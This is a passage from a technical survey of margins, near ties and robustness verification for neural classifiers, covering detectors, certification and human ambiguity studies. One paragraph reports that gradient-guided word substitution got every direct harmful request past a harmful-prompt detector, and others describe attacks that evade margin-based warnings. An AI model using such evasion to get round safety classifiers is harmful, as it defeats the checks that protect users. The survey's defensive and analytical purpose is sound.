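For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. If there are no ties in the rankings, a τ of 0.74 means that the two rankings agree on 87% of pairs of images. The table shows how well the margin identified images whose class could be changed by a change of 8/255 of the brightness range. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so random guessing would score 50%.

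| Networks | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 consistent networks | 0.68 to 0.85 | 93% to 98% | 12% to 33% |
| DI0, by margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| XU80, by margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| DI0, by learned score | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| XU80, by learned score | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The two exceptions, DI0 and XU80, were not unusually fragile, and XU80 was among the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the study. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly, but two networks are too few to tell whether this caused the problem.

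For these two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to use the values in the classifier's last hidden layer to predict the distance. They trained it on 5,000 images whose distances they had already estimated. The learned score in the table predicted distance much better than the margin did, so the hidden layer evidently contained information about distance that the margin did not reflect.

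They suggest that the margin reflects how far an image is from a change of class when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances. In the last hidden layer, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the distance to it is the difference between their scores divided by a constant for that pair. Ranking images by this difference therefore ranks them by their distance to that boundary. If equal steps in the image produce equal steps in that layer, the same ranking holds for distances measured in the image.

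*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) compares how far test images are from the decision boundary of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and from the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the last hidden layer, the boundary was farther away than the hull for most test images. In pixel space, the boundary was closer than the hull and very close to the images. The good results for networks trained for robustness therefore do not transfer automatically to a standard classifier, where small changes to the input may be able to change the predicted class of nearly every image.

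### Margins as a warning on incoming inputs

A deployed classifier can calculate the margin of every input with almost no extra computation and pass inputs with margins below a threshold to a person or a slower check. This requires only the scores, unlike run-time checks built from inferred preconditions. The warning concerns sensitivity to small changes rather than whether the answer is wrong, which in Xu and colleagues' classification of errors also depends on a human label.

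When L is unknown, the threshold can come from measurements. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the class can change only if the margin is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the scores. They apply six mild operations, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression, to a set of calibration images. For each image they record √2 times the largest change in the scores. With 1,000 calibration images and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. An image whose margin exceeds the threshold is certified to keep its class under all six operations.

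The calibration images need no labels, and in 84 runs the error rate never exceeded the chosen level. The guarantee applies only to these operations and to images from the same source as the calibration set. It limits how many images receive a certificate and still flip, as a share of all images, including those without certificates. If only a tenth of the images receive one, a level of 5% would allow half of the certificates to be wrong.

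A stricter method computes the range of scores that an input can reach. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, does this for a small classifier of toxic comments. The program represents each word as a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding, and updates eight internal numbers after each word:

new state = A · old state + B · embedding.

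The network outputs a single score s and classifies the comment as toxic if s is positive. If "not toxic" has a fixed score of 0, the margin is |s|.

When every number in every embedding can vary by up to δ, Thapliyal derives an interval for s by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each internal number. A comment is certified only if the whole interval lies on the correct side of zero. This is another form of the margin-to-distance bound, with half the interval's width replacing L times the distance.

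The matrix A determines how the interval grows with the length of the text. If the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1, each step shrinks the existing uncertainty before the next word adds more, and the width stays bounded. Thapliyal adds a penalty during training to bring the largest row sum below 1. On 600 held-out comments, the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate changed as follows:

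| Allowed change δ | With the penalty (largest row sum 0.999) | Without it (largest row sum 1.091) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0.3% |

Small margins were the main obstacle to certification. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of only 0.14, while the interval at δ = 0.001 typically extended 0.11 to 0.18 to either side, even with the penalty. Many of these comments scored too close to zero to be certified.

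The intervals can be too wide, although Thapliyal describes them as exact, because giving each internal number a separate range ignores how the numbers vary together, as h1 and h2 do in the small network. An input can therefore lack a certificate even when no permitted change flips its class. The permitted change, δ = 0.0001, is also well below the average difference between the embeddings of a word and a misspelling of it.

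### Attacks that end in a large margin

An attacker who makes the smallest change that switches the class leaves the input very close to the boundary, where a margin threshold easily catches it. In one of Yousefzadeh's examples, an altered image lay 0.0001 from the boundary in the last hidden layer, compared with 2.494 for the original. Yousefzadeh suggests treating any image that close to a boundary as a likely attack, and leaves attacks that stay far from the boundary to future work.

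An attacker can continue past the boundary and obtain a wrong answer with a large margin, which a warning based only on small margins would miss. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a standard method that keeps increasing the network's error while changing each pixel by no more than a fixed limit. When that limit was 2/255, a randomly chosen clean image had higher confidence than an attacked one only 37% of the time, so low confidence was worse than chance as a sign of attack. Checking whether the prediction survived the six mild operations raised the figure to 83%. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it too, but succeeds much less often.

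The margin-to-distance bound still limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change. If the original input has margin m and the attacker can move it by at most ε, reaching the boundary uses up at least m/L of that distance. The margin on the other side can then be at most

Lε − m.

From (0.9, 0.2) in the small network, an attacker with ε = 0.35 can reach (0.55, 0.55). The class changes from 1 to 3 with a margin of 0.2, the maximum the formula allows, so a warning threshold of 0.1 would miss the attack. The defender sees only the altered input and does not know m, so a threshold based on this bound has to be Lε, or 0.7. That threshold catches every such attack but also flags 99% of the square.

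Zhang, Zhu and colleagues build detectors on this inequality and replace the unknown L with a local estimate. In the simpler detector, a search within distance ε of the incoming image z produces a second image z′. Write q(z) and q(z′) for the lead of z's predicted class over its strongest rival at each image, which is negative if z′ has another class. When the estimate of L is substituted, the test

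q(z) + q(z′) ≤ L′cε

becomes q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which is true exactly when q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore raises an alarm whenever its search finds a tie or a change of class within ε, whatever the margin of z. This makes sense as a defence, because the original image is itself within ε of the attacked one and has a different class. A perfect search would catch every attack within the limit without any Lipschitz constant.

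But the search is imperfect, so the guarantee is partial. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack in the tests, but the formal condition held for only 62% to 82% of them. Checking that condition requires the original image, which a deployed system does not have. The detectors also raise false alarms, since many clean images lie within ε of a boundary too. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the second detector rejected 93.6% of clean images on a standard network and 32.2% on one trained on attacked images.

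All these limits hold only if the attacker stays within ε, and the defender chooses how to measure that distance. Thapliyal also trained a larger, nonlinear detector of harmful prompts, which the proof for the toxic-comment classifier does not cover. It gave direct harmful requests an average score of about 3.7, far above its boundary at zero, and small continuous changes to the embeddings barely moved the score. But an attacker who replaced whole words, guided by the detector's gradients, got all the direct requests past it.

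## When a near tie is a mistake and when it is not

The argument for calling near ties unsafe has three premises:

1. At a near tie, a small change to the input can flip the decision.
2. A flip can cause harm.
3. The correct class was clear, so a good classifier would have chosen it by a wide margin.

A near tie is a defect in the classifier if a small change to the input can flip the decision, the tied classes lead to different actions, and a careful person could tell the classes apart. If no small change can flip the decision, the small margin does no damage. If the tied classes lead to the same action, it does not matter which one the classifier picks. If a careful person could not tell the classes apart either, a near tie may be the best possible answer.

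### When a flip is unlikely or harmless

A small margin does not guarantee that a boundary is close, as the one-input network above showed. But in most networks trained for robustness, inputs with smaller margins tend to be closer to a boundary, so the premise is reasonable for those networks. Even then, an ordinary network assigns the same class to the same image every time, so a fragile decision flips only if something changes the input, such as camera noise, compression or an attacker.

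Whether a flip does harm depends on what people or machines do with the class. If classes 1 and 3 of the small network trigger the same action, the tie between them at (0.6, 0.4) has no consequences. One can then group the two classes and define the margin as the highest score in the leading group minus the highest score outside it. At (0.6, 0.4) this margin is 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the unsafe share of the square falls from 32% to 16%, because only the boundary with class 2 still counts.

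Afzal and colleagues tested affinity robustness, a property proposed by Leino and Fredrikson that makes a similar allowance. A user lists sets of classes that the network may confuse, such as tigers and leopards but not tigers and elephants. In the version tested, a change to a reference image is acceptable if the top class stays the same, or if the top two classes remain the same pair and both belong to one of the listed sets. On 90 queries about handwritten digits, allowing confusions such as 4 with 9 reduced violations only from 18 to 16. On 305 queries about CIFAR-10 photographs, violations fell from 44 to 29, but timeouts rose from 41 to 114, so the verifier may have missed some.

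Other confusions are dangerous. One network in the same study classified an 80 km/h speed limit sign as a 120 km/h sign, with 99.99% confidence, after a change of at most 5/255 in each pixel. A near-tie test would not have flagged the altered image. The study's traffic-sign networks keep only whether intermediate values are positive or negative, so the scores can jump, and a gradual change to the image may change the predicted class without producing a near tie.

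### Comparing the network's decision with a person's

The premise that the correct class was clear brings a human judge into the definition. Xu and colleagues do this explicitly. They start from an input to which the network and a person assign the same class, and then change the input slightly. Each of the two can keep the class, switch to another or be undecided. The network counts as undecided if its top probability does not exceed the second by more than a threshold. This gives nine combinations:

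| | Network keeps the class | Network switches class | Network is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps the class** | no error | adversarial example | uncertainty example |
| **Person switches class** | invariant example | no obvious error | uncertainty example |
| **Person is undecided** | adversarial example | adversarial example | no error |

In the usual kind of adversarial example, the network switches class although a person would not. In an invariant example, the input has changed enough that a person would switch class, but the network keeps the original one. An uncertainty example is an input that a person can classify but the network cannot.

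A near-tie test flags every input for which the network's top outputs are nearly equal. It catches both kinds of uncertainty example, but it also flags inputs on which the person is undecided, where a near tie is not an error. The test misses the other four errors because the network scores one class well above the rest in all of them.

The bottom row creates a bigger problem for the near-tie definition. When a person is undecided, Xu and colleagues count any clear decision by the network as an error. A classifier that kept a wide margin on every input would therefore err on every ambiguous one. If one accepts their table, requiring a wide margin makes sense only when the precondition excludes ambiguous inputs.

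The table also leaves out which classes are involved. If a person now sees a 5 where there was a 3, and the network now predicts an 8, both have switched class but one of them is wrong. Similarly, if a person hesitates between a truck and a bus while the network's output is nearly tied between a cat and a dog, the network's answer is useless, but the table records no error because both cases count as undecided.

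To show why uncertainty examples matter, Xu and colleagues describe a car that drives itself most of the time and returns control to the driver when necessary. On an uncertainty example, the car tries to hand back control in a situation that looks easy to the driver, who trusts the car to manage and may have stopped paying attention. The harm arises because a near tie triggers a handover that the driver does not expect, and it can occur without a flip. Without the handover rule, the car would act on the leading class, which might well be correct.

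Xu and colleagues' labelling rule compares only the top two probabilities, but they search for uncertainty examples near the point where all the decision boundaries meet. In one search, they made all classes almost equally likely without changing any pixel by more than 0.1. Such a search finds genuine uncertainty examples if a person can still classify the altered images. But it can miss every example that involves only two classes, such as a clear photograph of a truck for which the network gives "truck" and "bus" nearly equal probabilities and every other class a much lower one.

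### Images that people find ambiguous too

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being its correct label. Whether an input is truly ambiguous depends only on the classification problem, not on where a particular network's decision boundary lies. The definition is broad enough to include an image that is a 3 with probability 99.9% and an 8 with probability 0.1%, even though a good classifier should favour the 3 by a logit margin of about 6.9.

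If a band of ambiguous inputs separates two classes, the boundary of a good classifier runs inside that band. Where the boundary runs outside, the classifier misclassifies the clear inputs between the boundary and the band. Suppose people find the small network's inputs ambiguous between classes 1 and 3 when x1 − x2 is between 0.15 and 0.25. The network's boundary at 0.2 is in the right place because it falls inside this band. If class 3 had a constant score of 0.3 instead, the boundary would move to 0.3, and the network would assign clear members of class 1, those with x1 − x2 between 0.25 and 0.3, to class 3.

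A near tie on a clear input can therefore indicate errors nearby, but it does not prove them. In the original network, for example, an input with x1 − x2 = 0.28 has a margin of only 0.08. It is a clear member of class 1, and the network classifies it and all the clear inputs around it correctly.

Ambiguous images appear to be rare in standard test sets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images on which a classifier was least certain, out of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They found 18 that might be ambiguous, and considered only a few of those clearly so. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were ordinary digits that the network could not classify confidently. They judged ambiguity by eye, and they ranked the images by entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread across classes, so these are not exactly the 300 images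 with the smallest margins. Still, the result supports the near-tie definition for data of this kind, because an ambiguous image could explain few of the most uncertain outputs.

Weiss and colleagues could not collect enough ambiguous images, so they generated them. For each pair of classes, they trained 20 autoencoders on images of those two classes alone. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the path between the codes for 0 and 7 may run through codes for 4, so a point on that path could decode to a 4 instead of a mix of 0 and 7. Their training method pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters, and a point between the clusters decodes to an image with features of both.

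The method also provides the labels. During training, a second network called a discriminator learns how plausible a code is for each class. Weiss and colleagues scaled its two outputs to add up to 1 and used them as the probabilities of the two labels. They discarded autoencoders whose discriminators did poorly on clear images, and kept a test image only if its two probabilities differed by at most 0.25. A perfect classifier could have a margin of up to ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, on these images, so a tolerance of 0.1 would miss some of them even though they were designed to be ambiguous.

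They produced 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for MNIST, and the same numbers for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. When they reviewed 300 images from each set, they judged few of the digits to be failures. One was a plain 0 with a barely visible line inside it, which the discriminator had treated as possibly a 1. The clothing images are less convincing examples of real ambiguity. Hardly any real object could be either a shoe or a bag, so the method often just overlays the two.

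When networks were trained only on ordinary images, their top two classes were the two intended classes for only 32% of the ambiguous digits and 14% of the ambiguous clothing images. This is the same weakness as in Xu and colleagues' table, because a network can be undecided on an ambiguous image but between the wrong classes. After Weiss and colleagues added ambiguous images to the training set, the figures rose to 95% and 87%, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than half a percentage point. Networks can apparently learn to produce appropriate near ties, at least on simple images.

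### Telling ambiguous images from other difficult ones

Weiss and colleagues then used the networks trained on both ordinary and ambiguous images to test 16 detectors, programs that warn when a classifier's answer may be unreliable. The detectors had to distinguish ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult ones: ambiguous images, adversarial images, corrupted images, and images of the wrong kind, such as clothing given to a digit classifier. The table shows the AUROC for four of the detectors, with MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second.

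| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Wrong kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the top two probabilities | 96%, 91% | 79%, 61% | 78%, 70% | 79%, 72% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 97%, 92% | 79%, 61% | 78%, 72% | 79%, 74% |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 62%, 53% | 95%, 80% | 84%, 77% | 100%, 49% |
| Distance from training images inside the network (MDSA) | 31%, 32% | 94%, 86% | 87%, 83% | 98%, 95% |

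The detector in the top row is a near-tie test. It was much better at recognising ambiguous images than at recognising any of the other three kinds of input. This makes it awkward to treat near ties as defects, because the test is best at recognising inputs for which a near tie is the right answer. The result depends on the training, since these networks had learned from thousands of ambiguous images to divide the probability between two classes.

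MDSA has the opposite strengths. It compares the network's internal values for an image with those for training images of the predicted class. Its AUROC of 31% means that it usually rated an ambiguous image as *less* unusual than an ordinary one. Using both detectors could therefore help explain a small margin, which suggests ambiguity if the image is of a familiar kind and a lack of relevant training if it is unusual.

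### What people see at a network's boundary

Weiss and colleagues recommend an experiment with human participants as future work. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a large one with images of digits that they generated in two ways. One method steers an image until a network gives two chosen digits equal probability, and the other steers it until two networks confidently classify it as different digits. Both use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the result looking like handwriting. Without it, images near a boundary are often so noisy that people cannot recognise them.

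The researchers excluded 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, which left 116,715 answers for 19,943 images. People's answers varied on more than half of the images. On average, the answers for nearly 80% of the images fell mainly on one or both of the two intended digits. An image counted as a full success if the two digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. With about six answers per image, one participant choosing the other digit could be enough to meet the 10% minimum, so a "success" may be much less ambiguous than the word suggests.

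The network's uncertainty also poorly predicted which of these images people would find ambiguous. For VGG, a widely used image classifier, the rank correlation between the entropy of its output probabilities and the entropy of the human answers was only 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network further on the human answers. The selection of images may partly explain the low initial correlation, because correlations tend to be lower when nearly all the images are difficult. But the increase shows that the images contained information about human uncertainty that the original network's probabilities did not reflect.

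*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same approach to facial expressions, for example with faces that a network rates as both fearful and surprised. The entropy of people's judgements was mostly between 0.5 and 2.0, where zero would mean that everyone agreed. Fear and surprise are arguably closer than most pairs of digits, so we would expect people to disagree about such faces.

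### Counterexamples with a defensible label

The images in these experiments were meant to be ambiguous. Verifiers sometimes return ambiguous images too, though they aren't designed to. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens in tests of local robustness. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would also accept the network's new label. In one example, the original digit is a 0 that also resembles a 6, and the network labels the altered version a 6.

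Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition from 2021 to 2024, on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1,000 images for each network and size of change. Since people could not check thousands of counterexamples, they used other classifiers in place of the expert. They counted a label as acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers predicted it for MNIST, or at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10. They then checked the counterexamples for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network by hand.

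| Networks and method | Counterexamples with a defensible label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One MNIST network, by ensemble | 48 of 695 | 6.9% |
| The same network, by hand | 79 of 695 | 11.4% |
| One CIFAR-10 network, by ensemble | 12 of 615 | 1.95% |
| The same network, by hand | 35 of 615 | 5.7% |
| The MNIST network with a revised query, by hand | 22 of 682 | 3.2% |

Three of the published figures need correcting. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues give general rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each comes from a single network. Across all the networks and sizes of change, their counts give 5.7% and 3.4%. They also give the rate by hand for MNIST as 12.86%, but their counts give 11.4%, which agrees with their figure of 88.63% for genuine errors.

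The ensemble was a mediocre substitute for a person. On the MNIST network, it recognised 35 of the 79 defensible labels and accepted 13 that a person rejected. On CIFAR-10, it recognised 8 of the 35 defensible labels. The classifiers may share weaknesses with the network under test, or they may tend to agree on one label where a person would allow two.

In the revised query, the ensemble first lists the acceptable labels for the original image. The verifier then looks for an altered image on which some class outside the list scores at least as high as every class on it. If the original could be a 1 or a 7, a change from 7 to 1 no longer counts as a counterexample, but a change to 8 does. The share of defensible counterexamples fell to 3.2%, though Afzal, Gupta and colleagues checked this by hand for only one network and one size of change. Some remained because the ensemble is imperfect and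 because an altered image can resemble a digit that the original did not.

Ordinary robustness was wrong about the network on fewer of those images than the 11.4% figure suggests. The revised query increased the number of images proved robust only from 294 to 307. For most of the others, the verifier found a different counterexample near the same image, and a person judged 660 of these counterexamples to be genuine errors. Roughly 95% of the 695 images that failed the original query therefore had a real mistake nearby, even though the counterexample that query returned was sometimes a poor illustration of it.

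The revised query can handle near ties if it uses the grouped margin described earlier. The acceptable labels for each image form the group, and the highest score in the group must exceed every score outside it by more than the tolerance. If a digit could be either 1 or 7, a near tie between those two labels would pass, but a near tie between 7 and 8 would fail.

How often the correct class is clear at a near tie depends heavily on how one chooses the inputs, so these studies do not give a general figure. When Wei and colleagues generated natural-looking digits at a boundary, people disagreed about more than half of them. When a verifier searched for any change of class around ordinary digits, a person accepted the new label in about one case in nine.

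### Excusing low confidence or forbidding it

Even when the correct class is clear, there are two opposite ways to treat an uncertain output. The relaxed robustness of Afzal and colleagues excuses a change of class if the network makes it with low confidence. For a reference image x* and a threshold τ, it requires that

for every x with distance(x*, x) ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x*) or confidence(x) < τ.

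Strong robustness treats a large fall in confidence as a failure even if the class stays the same. It applies only to reference images with a confidence of at least τ1, and requires that

for every x with distance(x*, x) ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x*) and confidence(x) > τ2,

where τ2 is lower than τ1. In one example, a network classifies a photograph as a ship with 96.17% confidence. After a change of at most 16/255 in each pixel, the predicted class is still "ship", but the confidence is only 22.21%. The altered photograph satisfies ordinary and relaxed robustness but violates strong robustness with τ2 = 30%.

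The small network shows the difference around the reference input (0.9, 0.2), where its confidence is 47.5%. Let τ = 40%, τ1 = 45% and τ2 = 40%.

| Property | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | holds | fails |
| Relaxed robustness | holds | holds |
| Strong robustness | fails | fails |

With ε = 0.2, the class never changes, but at (0.7, 0.4) the confidence is only 37.8%. With ε = 0.3, the allowed inputs include (0.6, 0.5), which the network assigns to class 3 with 36.7% confidence. Relaxed robustness permits this change because the confidence is below 40%.

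Strong robustness still allows some near ties. Afzal and colleagues tested τ2 at 30%, 35% and 40% on photographs, and an output of 49% for the original class and 48% for another would pass at all three. Only a τ2 of at least 50% rules out every exact tie. Conversely, the ship at 22.21% need not be close to a tie, since the other nine classes could have less than 9% each.

Both properties also depend on thresholds that suit the network. Afzal and colleagues set τ1 at 57.5%, the average confidence over all their reference images. None of the MNIST images reached this level, so strong robustness held trivially for all of them. When they lowered τ1 to 22% for the MNIST networks and set τ2 at 17% or 20%, the property failed for every image it applied to. The traffic-sign networks, by contrast, classified all the reference images with 100% confidence. For these networks, 42 of the 45 queries failed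 at every relaxed threshold up to 98%, and the other three timed out. Relaxing the property made no difference because the networks were just as confident when they were wrong.

Relaxed robustness is the better fit for a system that can defer to a person. Afzal and colleagues point out that a user may check a low-confidence decision, so a confident mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a system refers every input with confidence below 80% to a person. If relaxed robustness holds with τ = 80%, the system never acts by itself on a changed class within ε of the reference image. The query's threshold must not be higher than the system's. If the system refers only inputs below 70%, a query with τ = 80% misses mistakes at 75% confidence that the system would act on.

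However, relaxed robustness does not limit how often the system defers. A system that referred every slightly noisy image would satisfy it but be nearly useless. It could also be dangerous if the person is not ready, like the inattentive driver in Xu and colleagues' example. Strong robustness is more suitable when the system must act alone or when handing over to a person is risky. If τ2 is set to the referral threshold, strong robustness guarantees that small changes to a confidently classified reference image never trigger a referral. A designer could require strong robustness for images that people find clear and relaxed robustness for the rest.

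Deferring also helps only if the person can do better than the network. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an implant confuses the network because few training images contained one, a doctor can probably still read the image, and her answer can serve as new training data. If the image does not contain enough information to decide, she cannot decide from it either. The useful output is then the probability itself, which the patient can consider when deciding whether to have another test.

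## Why admitting every input always yields a near tie

If the precondition admits every input, a query that forbids near ties fails for almost any classifier worth using, because an exact tie always exists somewhere. Three conditions are enough to guarantee one:

- the scores change continuously with the input,
- the classifier predicts at least two different classes, and
- the admitted inputs form a connected set, which means that the set does not fall into separate pieces.

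A ReLU network meets the first condition because it only adds, multiplies by constants and takes maxima. The square of inputs to the small network and the set of all images whose pixels can take any brightness between 0 and 1 both meet the third condition.

### A tie on every path

Let a and b be admitted inputs in classes A and B, joined by a path within the set. Let each class's region be the part of the path where no other class scores higher. At every point, some class has the highest score, so the regions cover the path. Each region is also closed. If a class has the highest score at a series of points that approach a limit, no other class scores higher at the limit, because the scores are continuous.

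The region of class A is closed, so it has a last point on the path. If that point is b, then A and B tie at b. Otherwise, other classes lead at all later points. There are finitely many classes, so at least one, C, leads at later points arbitrarily close to A's last point. The region of C is also closed, so it includes A's last point, and A and C tie there.

The result also holds for connected sets that contain no path between a and b. If no two regions shared a point, the region of A and the union of the others would divide the set into two separate pieces, which is impossible for a connected set.

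In the small network, (0.9, 0.2) belongs to class 1 and (0.5, 0.5) to class 3. A fraction t of the way along the straight line between them,

x1 − x2 = 0.7 − 0.7t.

This is also the score of class 1, while class 3 always scores 0.2. The two scores are equal at t = 5/7, where the input is about (0.614, 0.414). The margin falls from 0.5 to 0 at that point and then rises to 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, every input from 4/7 to 6/7 of the way along is a near tie.

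The tie need not involve the class predicted at the other end of the line. On the line from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.9), the prediction changes from class 1 to class 3 and then to class 2. Classes 1 and 3 tie at the first change, and classes 3 and 2 tie at the second, but classes 1 and 2 never tie for the lead.

Near ties in a square or a box of images always have positive area, even if the exact ties have zero area. This is because every input within τ/L of an exact tie has a margin of at most τ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin.

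The proof needs all three conditions. A classifier that always predicts the same class may never come near a tie. The first section's precondition that admits only (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) is not connected, and both inputs have a margin of 0.5. In the traffic-sign networks that Afzal and colleagues tested, scores can jump, so one class can overtake another without a tie.

### A test that good classifiers fail

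The query "no near ties anywhere" therefore gives the same answer for every continuous classifier that predicts at least two classes, so it can't be used to compare how good their boundaries are. An example with one input variable from *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) illustrates this. The training inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to one class, and 0.7 and 1 to the other. A linear classifier fitted with a standard machine-learning library labels all five correctly, but it switches class at about 0.695, only about 0.005 from the training input 0.7.

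A boundary at 0.55 would be 0.15 from the nearest training input on either side, which seems much safer. But both classifiers have an exact tie, so a verifier would report a violation for both. A classifier that always predicted the first class by a wide margin would pass, although it would get two of the five inputs wrong.

The same problem affects other properties that must hold for every input. For example, no classifier that meets the three conditions can have confidence above 50% on every input, because its confidence at an exact tie is at most 50%.

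Unrestricted global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class, is also impossible to satisfy. A series of steps no longer than ε can connect an input in one class to an input in another. Since the two inputs have different classes, at least one step must change the class, which violates the requirement. This argument does not need continuous scores, so it also applies to the traffic-sign networks.

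Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They are right about certificates that must cover every input, but a proof of local robustness around a particular photograph can still be valid and useful.

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, describes functions that seem to avoid this problem by having a strip between the classes where either label is acceptable. In his example with one input, the score of class 1 rises from 0 to 0.5, stays there for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and then rises to 1. The score of class 2 is one minus the score of class 1. If a tie counts as either class, every input has a class that is acceptable everywhere within 0.5 of it. (Wurm gives this distance as 1, but a distance of 1 from the input 0 reaches clear members of both classes.) He considers such functions unlikely to result from normal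 training. They also would not avoid near ties, since every input in the strip is an exact tie.

### Digital images

A typical image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so brightness changes in steps of 1/255. The set of such images is finite and therefore disconnected, so the proof does not apply to it. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task itself* (2023) uses the same distinction between connected and disconnected sets to argue that a classifier with discrete outputs can be stable only on a disconnected set.

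Because pixel values are discrete, there may be no exact ties, but there are usually still near ties. Any image can be turned into any other by changing one pixel value at a time by one increment. If the network assigns the two images to different classes, at least one of these changes switches its prediction from a class i to another class j. Let m be the margin before that change and m′ the margin after it. The score of i exceeds that of j by at least m before the change, and the score of j exceeds that of i by at least m′ after it. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at least m + m′.

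Now suppose that changing one pixel value changes the difference between any two scores at a rate of at most K per unit of brightness. One step can then change it by at most K/255, so

m + m′ ≤ K/255.

The smaller of the two margins is at most K/510. A near tie therefore remains whenever

K ≤ 510τ.

For a tolerance of 0.1, K can be as high as 51. At that rate, turning one pixel from black to white would change the difference between two scores by 51, which is a very strong response to a single pixel.

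In the small network, K is 1, so some input on the grid must have a margin of at most 1/510, or about 0.002. Some inputs on the grid tie exactly, because 0.2 equals 51/255. If class 3 scored 0.201 instead, no input on the grid would tie exactly, but inputs with x1 − x2 = 51/255 would have a margin of 0.001.

A steep enough network can avoid near ties on the grid. Multiplying all the scores in this modified network by 1,000 raises its smallest margin on the grid to 1, so it passes a test with a tolerance of 0.1. Passing doesn't show that the network is safe, because its predictions are unchanged and a single step can still replace a lead of 1 for class 3 with a lead of 2.9 for class 1.

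Inputs that consist entirely of categories, such as a person's occupation or region, are a more serious exception. They have no small steps, and changing one category may change the scores a lot. But for digital images, unrestricted global robustness remains impossible for any ε of at least 1/255, because the sequence of one-step changes still leads from one class to another.

### Exempting inputs near the boundary

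Some inputs must lie near a boundary, so useful classifiers can satisfy a global property only if it makes an exception for those inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output that means "no decision". Two inputs within ε of each other must then have the same class unless the network returns "no decision" for at least one of them.

To build such a network, they calculate how far each score could change within a given distance of the input. The network returns "no decision" if these changes might give another class the highest score. For the small network and a distance of 0.05, this happens when |x1 − x2| is between 0.1 and 0.3. These are exactly the inputs that are unsafe under a near-tie definition with a tolerance of 0.1, and they make up 32% of the square.

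Athavale and colleagues use low confidence as the exception instead. Their property for pairs of nearby inputs, confidence-based global robustness, amounts to relaxed robustness around every input. It requires that for all x and y whose coordinates each differ by at most ε,

confidence(x) > κ implies class(x) = class(y).

The threshold κ has to be high enough to exempt more than exact ties. With two classes and κ = 50%, the property still covers every input without an exact tie, so it fails wherever two such inputs lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.

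The property compares pairs of inputs because a condition on a single confident input would be trivially true. Suppose the precondition admits only inputs with a confidence above 80%, and the postcondition requires a margin above 0.1. Every network satisfies this query because a confidence above 80% already guarantees a margin of more than 1.386. Checking whether high confidence protects an input from small changes requires comparing its class with its neighbours' classes.

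This kind of property is called a 2-safety property because a counterexample consists of two runs of the network. Athavale and colleagues copy the network and treat the original and the copy as one network with twice as many inputs and units, so that an existing verifier can search for a pair of inputs that breaks the property. In 2024, this worked for small networks trained on tabular data. For three of their four datasets, they proved robustness at thresholds above 50% in 50 seconds or less.

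### One confident input or two

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call the 2024 property asymmetric because only x has to be confident. They propose a symmetric version, in which a change of class counts as a violation only if both inputs are confident:

confidence(x) > κ and confidence(y) > κ imply class(x) = class(y).

They give an example that separates the two properties. A network takes one input x and gives its two classes the scores x and 0. With κ = 75%, an input is confident if it is above ln 3 (about 1.10) or below −ln 3. With ε = 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the asymmetric property, because they are exactly 1.5 apart and the network assigns 1.1 to the first class with just over 75% confidence and −0.4 to the second with about 60%. No pair violates the symmetric property, because confident inputs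 from different classes are at least 2 ln 3 (about 2.20) apart.

The asymmetric property requires every confident input to be more than ε away from any input in another class, while the symmetric property requires only that the confident regions of different classes be more than ε apart, with the boundary anywhere between them. A network that satisfies the asymmetric property at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric property at that threshold or any higher one.

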